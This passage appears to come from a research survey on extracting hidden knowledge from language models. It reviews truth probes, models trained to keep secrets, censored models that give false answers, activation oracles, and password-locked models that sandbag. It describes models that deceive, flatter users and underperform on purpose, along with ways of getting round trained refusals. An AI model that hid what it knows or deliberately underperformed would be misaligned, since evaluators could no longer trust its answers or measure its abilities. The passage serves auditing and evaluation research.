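Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because the sorting method puts an error in the associated group only if the model relies on the subject at least as much as it does for a typical correct answer. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention measurements and show that interventions elsewhere in the network give the same result. Their probe also reads only the last layer, and 0.69 is well above chance. A probe that ranks "Chicago" and "Honolulu" as rival answers, as in *Inside-Out*, can't rely on the subject's fame.

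### Typos, translations and Yoda

If a model holds a fact in a general form, odd spelling should make little difference. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering their words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by how low a probability the model assigned to the text. They also trained new probes on each altered dataset, so a low score can't be due only to a probe trained on the original statements failing to transfer.

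Probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false plain statements with an AUC of at least 0.96. The score fell as the text became less familiar, and it fell just as steeply for questions that the model normally answers correctly. Performance fell faster still when Haller and colleagues gave the model six worked examples and asked it whether the statement was true. Prompting therefore didn't solve the problem, though they didn't try asking the model to correct the spelling before judging.

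They conclude that the knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording. But a typo in the name of a town can remove the information needed to identify it, and a person would score lower too. Machine translation also adds its own errors. Negation is a cleaner test because it leaves the names intact, and it had no effect on the retrained non-linear probes. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, lost the most and Gemma 3 4B lost almost nothing, which is hard to explain if language models in general store knowledge in a brittle way. The experiment shows that the signal at the end of a garbled sentence is weak, but it doesn't show that the model would fail to state the fact when asked in ordinary English.

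### Tests from 2026

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, offer one explanation for earlier failures on negated sentences. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was close to zero, so the probes classified nearly every true sentence as false. The same kind of probe worked well in the middle layers. The early probes had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated.

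They also found that the prompt changes what a probe can detect. When they put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost unrelated to those found without the question. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic carried over only weakly to facts about cities without the question, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with it. Prompting a model to evaluate a statement may produce a signal that is absent when the model only reads it, so combining prompting with probing may work best.

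Questions that required more steps still caused problems. A probe trained to check counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five, though a probe trained directly on the longer lists reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so some of the failures may have occurred because the model did not know the answer, rather than because the answer was hidden.

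*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) responds more directly to the claim that nothing carries over. The researchers attach "True" or "False" to each of a model's own answers and train a probe to tell whether the attached word is right. Each answer appears with both words, so its length or style alone can't predict the label. Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, probes trained only on trivia scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. They scored higher than ordinary correct-or-incorrect probes in five of six comparisons.

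This is modest but real transfer. However, the balancing doesn't remove every shortcut. If wrong answers tend to be long, a probe can learn that "False" is right after a long answer and "True" after a short one. A linear probe can't combine these two clues unless the model has already done so, but the small neural networks that Bhandari and colleagues favour can. Those networks did better than linear probes in most of the tests, and part of their lead may come from such combinations. Training a network on only the text of the answers, with the same attached words, would show how much. The main results also compare the probes only with other probes, so they don't show whether the probes transfer better than the logits, which Orgad and colleagues found carry over about as well.

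*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: those true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as moral judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This is evidence against the model having a separate representation of truth for each kind.

The same probes almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic answers, with an AUC of about 0.55. To elicit these answers, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model switched to the user's choice. Some of these switches may not be lies, because a model that was unsure to begin with may reasonably defer to the user.

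Instruction tuning seems to make this problem worse. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected the sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.74 in the base 70B model and 0.62 in the tuned version. For an 8B model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59.

A probe trained on all the types together, sycophancy included, did well on every one. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues take this to mean that a general direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But pushing the model's hidden states along that direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, whereas pushing them along directions specific to one type of truth strengthened it. The model may therefore encode a general signal that it doesn't use to produce its answers. Finding that signal also required labelled examples of each type of falsehood, which an investigator looking for an unknown type would not have.

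## Models trained to withhold what they know

The quirky models gave the right answer again once the prompt named Alice. A model can also learn to use a piece of information while telling any user who asks that it doesn't have it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to do this and compared ways of eliciting the secret. Some of the same researchers then tried similar methods on Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive subjects. Those models were not built for an experiment, so a method that works on both groups deserves more trust than one that works only on purpose-built models.

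### A word, an instruction and a gender

The first kind of model is a version of Gemma 2 9B that plays a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints in 300 example conversations.

The second is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. It receives an ordinary question and an instruction written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The instruction might be to answer in the style of a telegram. The model answers the question and follows the instruction, but its output never reveals what the instruction was.

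The third, again based on Gemma 2 9B, answers as though it knows the user's gender. If a user asks how much iron to eat each day, one version gives the recommendation for women and another gives the one for men. If the user asks what gender they have on record, both versions answer that they can't tell.

All three models were also trained on examples of refusing requests for the secret, from 150 examples for the word to 5,000 for the encoded instruction. They use their secrets in ordinary conversation, whereas password-locked models show a hidden ability only when the prompt contains a password.

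Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that a model can do well only if it uses the secret. They asked the first model to think of any word and hint at it, and GPT-4 rated how clearly 1,000 hints pointed to the secret word. They gave the second model 20 encoded instructions that it had not seen in training. The third answered 400 two-option questions whose right answers depend on the user's gender. The trained models did far better than the originals, and about as well as the originals did when the researchers told them the secret.

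This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the model's behaviour depends on the information. The encoded instruction is the least convincing of the three secrets, because the model withholds only the decoded version of text that is already visible. The original Llama can already decode some Base64, and anyone can decode it with a free online tool.

### How a weaker model scored the methods

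The researchers scored each method by how much it helped another model, the auditor, guess the secret. The auditor was always smaller than the model under study, because people who audit future systems may have only weaker models to help them. Gemma 3 4B guessed the word and the gender, and Llama 3.1 8B guessed the encoded instruction. The researchers chose Llama because it can't decode Base64, so it couldn't succeed without the method's help.

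The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for and received one question, the model's response and whatever the method had extracted. It had one guess at the word and one at the gender, where random guessing would be right half the time. It had five guesses at the encoded instruction, and GPT-4 rated how close the best one was, from 0 to 100.

One white-box method was the logit lens, which here scored tokens from a middle layer's hidden state. The auditor received the tokens with the highest scores, up to 200 of them. A variant skipped the scoring step and listed the tokens whose own number lists most resembled the hidden state. Sparse autoencoders supplied either short descriptions of the features active in a hidden state or the tokens closest to those features. Many features are active in almost any text, so the researchers ranked each feature $f$ by

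$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar a_f$ is its average activity at the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is the share of tokens in ordinary text that activate it. A feature with an average activity of 2 that fires on 1% of tokens scores 9.2. One with an activity of 5 that fires on half of all tokens scores only 3.5.

The most successful black-box methods had the model continue a disclosure that the researchers had started. In one version, they wrote the opening of the model's reply as the start of an admission, and the model continued it. In the other, they wrote the opening of the user's next message, and the model completed it. The second version is based on the idea that training teaches the model to keep secrets only when it writes as the assistant, so it may reveal them when it writes as the user.

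The table gives the auditor's scores when the user had asked for the secret directly, which the models had trained to resist.

| What the auditor received besides the response | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the hidden state | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
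| Sparse autoencoder, tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| A response sampled with noise in the hidden states | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| A response after many examples of broken secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Continuation of the model's own reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Continuation of the user's message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Having the model continue a disclosure scored above 95 for both the instruction and the gender. The white-box methods also helped, but less. The best white-box method for the instruction was among the weaker ones for the gender, so an auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which of these methods to use.

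The comparison somewhat favors the black-box methods, because a continuation states the secret in plain words, whereas the white-box tools produce long lists from which a small model has to pick out the relevant items. The 4B auditor processed these lists so poorly that the researchers had to give them to it in stages. A stronger auditor, or a person, might extract more information from the same lists.

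Continuations also depend heavily on how they begin. Ten openings for the gender model's reply scored from 45% to 88% on a separate set of validation prompts, and six scored below 60%, little better than guessing. The choice of opening mattered little for the encoded instruction, where all ten scored at least 98%. The researchers could pick the best opening because they knew the answers, but someone trying to find a real secret would not know them. Writing part of the user's message also requires access that not every provider offers.

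### Why the word stays hidden

Almost no method recovered the secret word when the user asked for it directly. Ten openings for the model's reply all scored zero on the validation prompts. Cywiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word. When they combined a continuation with a request for the word in another language, success rose notably. So the training seems to have suppressed the English word more than the concept.

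The white-box methods fail for a different reason. A model can refuse a direct request without using the word, so the word may not be in its hidden states at that moment. When the user asked for a hint instead, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the hint alone, and 84% of the time when it also saw tokens extracted with the logit lens. Tokens extracted the same way from the original Gemma lowered the auditor's score to 19%, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. For this secret, the timing of the extraction mattered much more than the choice of white-box method.

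As the 42% result shows, a single hint was often enough for a small model, so an auditor who could keep asking questions would probably do much better. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might uncover all three secrets without any special method.

An earlier draft of the paper reported much better white-box results for the secret word. For that draft, the researchers had trained the word and gender models only on conversations connected with their secrets. This biased the models' hidden states towards the secret in general, so the tools picked it up far too easily, and the better results were largely due to this narrow training. The researchers then retrained the models with at least ten times as much unrelated chat, and the table shows results for the retrained models.

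Even the revised models learned their secrets in one short round of fine-tuning. A secret learned over months of varied training may be spread more widely through a model's hidden states, which would make it harder to find with white-box tools.

### False answers on censored topics

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models from Chinese developers instead of models with planted secrets. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often make false statements or refuse to answer. But they occasionally answer the same questions truthfully, which shows that they hold at least some of the facts.

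The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten of these to tune the methods and 90 to test them. They scored refusals above false answers when selecting questions, so the test favours questions that draw false answers. They expect that disabling refusals would have easily beaten the other methods on questions the models always refuse.

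The researchers built an answer key by asking GPT-4.1 mini, which answers freely on these subjects, each question 20 times. They kept statements that appeared at least three times and that another model judged true, leaving more than 1,500 facts. For a question about why the police detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the facts include his part in drafting Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms.

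They tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with ten responses per question. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each response stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. In the table, a fact counts as recovered if more of the ten responses state it than contradict it, and as contradicted if the reverse is true.

| Percentage of facts | 32B: recovered | 32B: contradicted | 8B: recovered | 8B: contradicted |
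|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Plain question, with thinking | 74.2 | 19.3 | 22.3 | 45.6 |
| Instruction to be honest | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Continuation of the model's own reply | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Continuation of the user's message | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Sixteen examples in the prompt | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Text completion without the chat format | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
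| Refusal direction removed from the model | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Hidden states pushed towards truthfulness | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

Asking the larger model the same plain question ten times works fairly well. A single response contains 45% of the facts on average, while ten together contain 69%. The user still has to decide which of the conflicting responses to believe, and taking the majority answer works only when more responses contain the fact than contradict it.

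Thinking had recovered many facts that models could not recall directly, but it made little difference here, which makes sense if the problem is not recall. The researchers also tried five wordings of an instruction to be honest and kept the best one for each model. This raised the 32B model's score by seven points but did not improve the 8B model's.

### Why unrelated examples help

The sixteen examples were questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, with truthful answers that the same model had written earlier. The responses also became notably more truthful when the researchers filled the prompt with ordinary chat that had nothing to do with facts or honesty, so following the pattern of honest answers may not fully explain why the examples worked.

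Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a long conversation weakens the censorship regardless of topic. Developers may have trained the models mostly on sensitive questions that open a conversation, so a question that arrives after sixteen exchanges would be unlike anything in that training. On the logic test, by contrast, examples helped by shifting the decision threshold.

Length is a plausible but incomplete explanation. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and fell at 32, but it should have kept growing if only length mattered. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, often wrote in its thinking that the user had been asking a range of factual questions, and then answered the sensitive one. For that model, the content of the examples seems to have mattered too.

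Text completion leaves out the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so the model continues a document as a base model would. The document that worked best presented a censored system's evasive reply, followed by the start of a reply from a more objective one. This prompt both removes the chat format and gives the model the role of an unbiased speaker. Casademunt and colleagues attribute much of the success to the role, so the result doesn't show what removing the format would do by itself.

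Both methods, which need no training or access to hidden states, also worked on much larger models. Ten plain responses from DeepSeek-R1 recovered 26% of the facts, compared with 87% using text completion and 92% using examples. The corresponding figures were 41%, 92% and 87% for MiniMax-M2.5, and 40%, 81% and 67% for Qwen3.5-397B.

### Training for honesty in general

Fine-tuning recovered the most facts from the 8B model, raising the share from 26% to 73%. In each training example, an assistant answered a question, either truthfully or under hidden instructions to mislead. The user then asked whether the answer was honest, and the model was trained on a truthful reply. The examples had nothing to do with China and contained none of the censored facts, so the training can't have taught the model those facts.

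Longer answers alone don't explain the fine-tuned model's higher score. A longer answer would include more facts but also have more chances to contradict them, and the share of contradicted facts instead fell from 44% to 20%.

It is less clear that the focus on honesty caused the improvement. On the ten tuning questions, training on a standard set of chat examples with no special focus on honesty also made the models more truthful. This benefit disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2, another censored model, rewrote the answers in that set. The original answers may have passed on some habits of the Western model that wrote them. The honesty examples in the main test don't have this problem, because Qwen3-32B generated them. They also did better than ordinary chat examples, so some of the effect probably comes from honesty.

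For the 32B model, fine-tuning recovered only 77% of the facts, fewer than examples or text completion did. The best method for one model was among the weaker methods for the other, even though both models come from the same family. An investigator would therefore benefit from trying several methods and combining the results.

### The method that stopped working

Having the model continue the user's message, which had been the best method for every planted secret, was the worst method on the censored topics and did worse than asking a plain question. The 8B model usually ended the user's message after a few words, so it revealed hardly anything. The 32B model completed the message and then wrote the assistant's answer, which was nearly always censored.

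The difference is partly due to what the investigator wants to know. A user's message can naturally include a gender or a short instruction, but it seldom includes an account of what happened in Xinjiang, because users ask for such accounts rather than write them. The idea behind the method may also apply less well to models censored by their developers. Cywiński and colleagues trained their models for a few epochs to keep secrets only when writing as the assistant, whereas a developer's censorship could affect more than the assistant's replies.

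Writing the start of the model's reply for it held up better, with gains of nine and ten points, but these fall far short of the near-perfect scores on two of the planted secrets. Results from the artificial models alone would have been misleading about how well both methods work.

Casademunt and colleagues tested white-box methods, which read or change a model's internals. When they looked for censored facts with a sparse autoencoder, most of its features only reflected the words already in the text. Changing the internals was more effective. Removing the direction associated with refusal, or pushing the hidden states towards truthfulness, worked about as well as the best prompts for the 32B model but clearly worse for the 8B model.

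### Judging their own false answers

A user who can't get a true answer may still be able to detect a false one. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its own responses as if another system had written them, and asked it whether they were accurate. They left out ambiguous responses and measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false responses a method flags and the share of true responses it accepts.

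| Balanced accuracy (%) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as the judge | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| The model, judging the response as another system's | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| The model, asked whether its own last response was accurate | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| The model after honesty fine-tuning, judging as another system's | 79.8 | 85.8 |
| Linear probe | 71.3 | 82.7 |

A model that gives false answers can therefore recognise most of them as false. This is the same gap between producing and recognising an answer, but here the cause is training that discourages the model from producing what it recognises. The result depends heavily on how the question is framed. When the researchers asked the 8B model about its own last response, it reported errors in true responses more often than in false ones.

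The probe learned from 306 pairs of identical statements, none about censored topics. In each pair, the user had told the model to be accurate for one copy and inaccurate for the other. The probe did as well as the model's own written verdicts for the 8B model and 15 points worse for the 32B model, but it takes much less compute than they do.

The probe's errors suggest that its threshold was badly placed. It flagged 43% of the 32B model's true responses. For the 8B model, it flagged only 3% of the true responses but missed nearly a third of the false ones. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of responses in ordinary chat. With a threshold fitted to each model on a few labelled responses, the probe might have come closer to the prompt's performance. However, it is uncertain how well the probe ranks the responses, because its AUC on the ten tuning questions was only about 0.55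 for both models.

Either method could do well by relying on tone instead of facts, because censored answers tend to praise the government and sound like official statements. Testing both methods on true statements written in the official style and false ones written in the style of a human rights report would show how far their judgements depend on content.

### Asking another model about the hidden states

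In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about hidden states from the original. The trained copy, called an Activation Oracle, answers in sentences, whereas the logit lens and sparse autoencoders produce lists that somebody has to interpret.

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its hidden states at one layer.
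2. The oracle receives a prompt with a question in plain English and a row of placeholder tokens.
3. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one recorded state to each placeholder's own hidden state.
4. Training adjusts the oracle until its answers match the known ones.

The recorded states can be much larger or smaller than the oracle's own, so the third step rescales them:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

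Here $h$ is the placeholder's hidden state, $v$ is the recorded one, and the double bars mean a vector's length. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 200, the formula shrinks $v$ to length 10 before adding it.

The training set has about a million examples. Some ask what instructions the original model was following, and others ask yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. The largest group, 600,000 examples, asks the oracle to predict the words just before or after the place the states come from. These examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

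Karvonen and colleagues then applied oracles to the secret-keeping models, whose hidden states the oracles had never received in training. After a direct request, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It scored 59% against 52% on the encoded instruction, and it also beat the white-box methods at identifying the user's gender. The secret-word comparison is slightly uneven because Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 secret-word models, while the earlier figures come from three.

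The oracle does better than prompting on the word, where continuing the user's message had reached 7%, but far worse on the encoded instruction, where the same method had reached 97%. The oracle needed only one question, though the researchers chose that question and the positions of the hidden states with some care. For the word, a single token at the start of the assistant's turn worked best.

### Reading the hidden states or guessing

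An oracle is a capable language model, so it can produce a plausible answer to almost anything. Karvonen and colleagues note that it isn't trained to express uncertainty and often answers when it has little information. A right answer could come from the hidden states in the way the researchers hope, but it could also come from the oracle's own knowledge or from its reconstruction of words near the recorded position.

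*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two predecessors of the oracles for this. One of them, which also trains a model to answer questions about hidden states, got 64% of a set of factual questions right on Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama also scored 64% when it was given the original text instead of the hidden states. Success on such questions therefore doesn't show what the method reads from the hidden states.

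Li and colleagues then taught a model about invented people with invented countries and foods, which no other model could know. Given that model's hidden states, both earlier methods got every question wrong. Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, teaching invented facts to the describing model and taking hidden states from a model that had never learned them. A faithful description would have contained none of the facts, but the trained method still averaged 27% accuracy across six kinds of question, compared with 24% when the model under study did know the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for part of both figures, but the source of the hidden states made no visible difference.

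The newer oracles do somewhat better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, shuffling their tastes and home countries so that the names gave no clue to them. The model read only a sentence with the person's name, and the oracle had to say, for example, what that person liked to eat. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so they must have gotten some information from the hidden states.

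It is not much, however, given that the trained models answered more than 80% of the same questions correctly when asked directly. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but versions with less varied training did equally well.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles on censored Qwen3 models. While a model gave a censored answer about Falun Gong, Tiananmen Square or the Uyghurs, they asked the oracle, which reads a model's hidden states, what the model was hiding. The oracle gave sensible answers, but so did an ordinary copy of Qwen that had only read the conversation, and its answers were more detailed on two of the three subjects. The oracle also revealed more without the hidden states than with them.

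An oracle for Qwen3 is a version of Qwen3 with the same knowledge of these events. Training it to answer varied questions seems to have loosened its censorship, much as ordinary chat training did in experiments by Casademunt and colleagues, so it talks about Tiananmen Square from its own memory. This can't happen in the same way with the secret word, because the oracle comes from a copy of Gemma that never learned it. The oracle could still guess the word by luck, and asking it about hidden states from the original Gemma would show how often that happens.

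Jakkli and colleagues also built a test in which reconstructing the nearby words can't help. A model worked on a problem that either contained all the necessary information or lacked a key detail, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers collected 54 short phrases that could appear in the model's reasoning in either case, so the words were the same but the hidden states differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing detail. When the researchers also asked the oracle for the answer to a sum that the model was about to give, "10" and "12" came up for every problem.

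Some results do suggest that the oracle uses the hidden states. When the researchers nudged a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. A model reading that text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without hidden states.

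### Better oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training of activation oracles to discourage vague and invented answers. They took examples from the model's reasoning, wrote questions about what it would do next, and supplied hidden states from several layers at once. The oracles became more specific and invented less, though they still made things up frequently. They also changed their answers more often when the same words came from different contexts, a sensitivity that had been missing in the swimming-pool test.

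Some of the earlier failures came from a misplaced threshold. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for answers that give in to the user's opinion, an original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83, so its logits separated the cases well. The threshold doesn't explain the whole disagreement with Jakkli and colleagues, who also measured AUC on such a task and found only 0.60. Their test used 20 prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

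For open questions, Bauer and colleagues suggest asking ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight responses agree. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this rule. With it, the oracle answered only 19.4% of the cases but was right in 94.3% of those. The rule discards more than half of the correct answers, but an investigator can have some trust in the answers that remain. It doesn't filter out errors that the oracle makes every time, such as "10" and "12" for every sum.

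When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for a single task, the oracles usually matched a linear probe but never clearly beat it. However, an oracle can take questions that nobody planned for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples for each question. In an early experiment, they also trained a model on the same tasks using the preceding text instead of the hidden states, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider that single run strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would be of little use for monitoring a model whose text the investigator can already read.

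The secret-keeping tests also give the investigator a copy of the model from before it learned the secret, which may not exist in practice. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe...*, oracles trained from models that already had a hidden quirk rarely identified it. Some unwanted behaviours appear during pretraining, and for those there may be no clean copy from which to train an oracle.

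## Locked capabilities: prompting compared with a little training

A skill such as programming comes in degrees, so an evaluator who sees a poor score has to ask how much better the model could do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made this measurable in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding skills on purpose. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well without supplying the capability itself. For French vocabulary, the prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a dictionary.

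They trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to copy the answers of a much weaker model when it didn't. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the other prompts contained a different sentence in its place, so the model had to learn the exact words.

The password works much as the name "Alice" did in the quirky models, but the aim here was to test further training instead of probes. The score with the password is the ceiling, and a method that doesn't use it is judged by how much of the gap it closes between the score without the password and that ceiling.

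### How few demonstrations were enough

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: programming problems, competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations.

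The difference makes sense. A model that guesses picks the right letter a quarter of the time, so one correct letter hardly distinguishes good answers from poor ones. But a correct program contains hundreds of tokens that the weak model would seldom have written.

Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored the others, and training on code helped with mathematics and vice versa. Much of this transfer remained even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

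Fine-tuning fell short in two situations. On the code explanations, it never reached the ceiling with demonstrations from a reference set, but it came very close with demonstrations from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote the demonstrations, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their own ceiling, however many demonstrations they received.

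Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write good demonstrations but somebody can check answers. It makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earned a reward. In each of 50 rounds in one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on 64 of its best attempts. This recovered most of the skill at programming and at explaining errors. It did badly on mathematics, because the locked model was copying a model so weak at the subject that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

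These locks may be easier to open than locks that arise naturally. In small models trained from scratch on a toy task, a lock built in from the start took two to four times as much data to undo as one added by fine-tuning. On two of the four main tasks, even training on the weak model's answers slightly raised the score, which suggests that almost any further training disturbs the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts, so they consider these models a poor test of prompting.

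### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues studied prompting. They built ordinary password-locked models and a tougher type that uses circuit-breaking, a technique that pushes a model's hidden states on chosen prompts away from their usual values. An ordinary lock teaches the model to give a different answer, but circuit-breaking also disrupts the internal states that would lead to the good one.

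On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the real ability of both types of locked model. Activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model answers, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models, possibly because a prompt has to overcome the lock for a single token in a multiple-choice test but for hundreds of tokens in a row in a program. Combining methods helped, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can use it.

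That recommendation doesn't hold in every case. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested both types of lock on versions of Mistral, using multiple-choice questions. The table below includes LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged.

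| Accuracy (%) | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply written for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training a few selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

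Both kinds of prompt clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models. On the tuned circuit-broken model, they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning may have done worse because it had too few examples. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers compare using four demonstrations with using sixteen, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple choice. Results also varied a lot between repeated runs, by about 17 points for full fine-tuning on the first model.

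The last row shows a white-box method. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Niyigaba and colleagues trained only the heads whose coordination with other heads drops most when a model underperforms. This method did best or nearly best among the training methods on all four models.

They also tested models with no lock at all, which had simply received a prompt with a reason to fail and an instruction to do so. These are the results on MMLU:

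| Accuracy (%) | Told to fail | Start of reply written | Five worked examples | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 74.5 |

An evaluator who relied on worked examples would get a good estimate for Qwen and a terrible one for Llama.

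However, some of these bad scores are evidence that the model knows answers it doesn't give. With four options, a score well below 25% is hard to get without knowing which answers to avoid. Suppose a model knows a share $s$ of the answers, always avoids the right one when it knows it, and guesses otherwise. Its accuracy is then $(1-s)/4$. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Mistral-24B scored 6.4% after five worked examples, which gives $s = 74\%$. Fine-tuning later raised its score to about 86%. The estimate assumes that every reply named one of the options, since unreadable replies would also lower the score.

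### Counting the numbers that training changes

Researchers know how well a password-locked model can perform because they hid the skill themselves. When fine-tuning improves an ordinary model, it is unclear whether the training uncovered a skill or taught it. One way to find out is to limit how much the training can change the model.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The share of the gap closed rises with the number of trained parameters along an S-shaped logistic curve. This pattern holds across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

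The argument rests on how little a small add-on can store. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took it further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, with an add-on that can shrink to a single trained number. Using 13 numbers of 16 bits each, they raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 76% to 91%. Those numbers occupy 26 bytes, as much as the text "Halifax lies in Yorkshire." That is too little space for a course in arithmetic, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed.

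Choosing the parameters for their usefulness could add more information than the training does. Specifying which 13 out of 8 billion to train would take about 395 bits, nearly twice what the 13 numbers can hold. Random selection avoids this problem in the first study, and Morris and colleagues avoid it by passing their numbers through fixed random matrices.

### Where the argument is weaker

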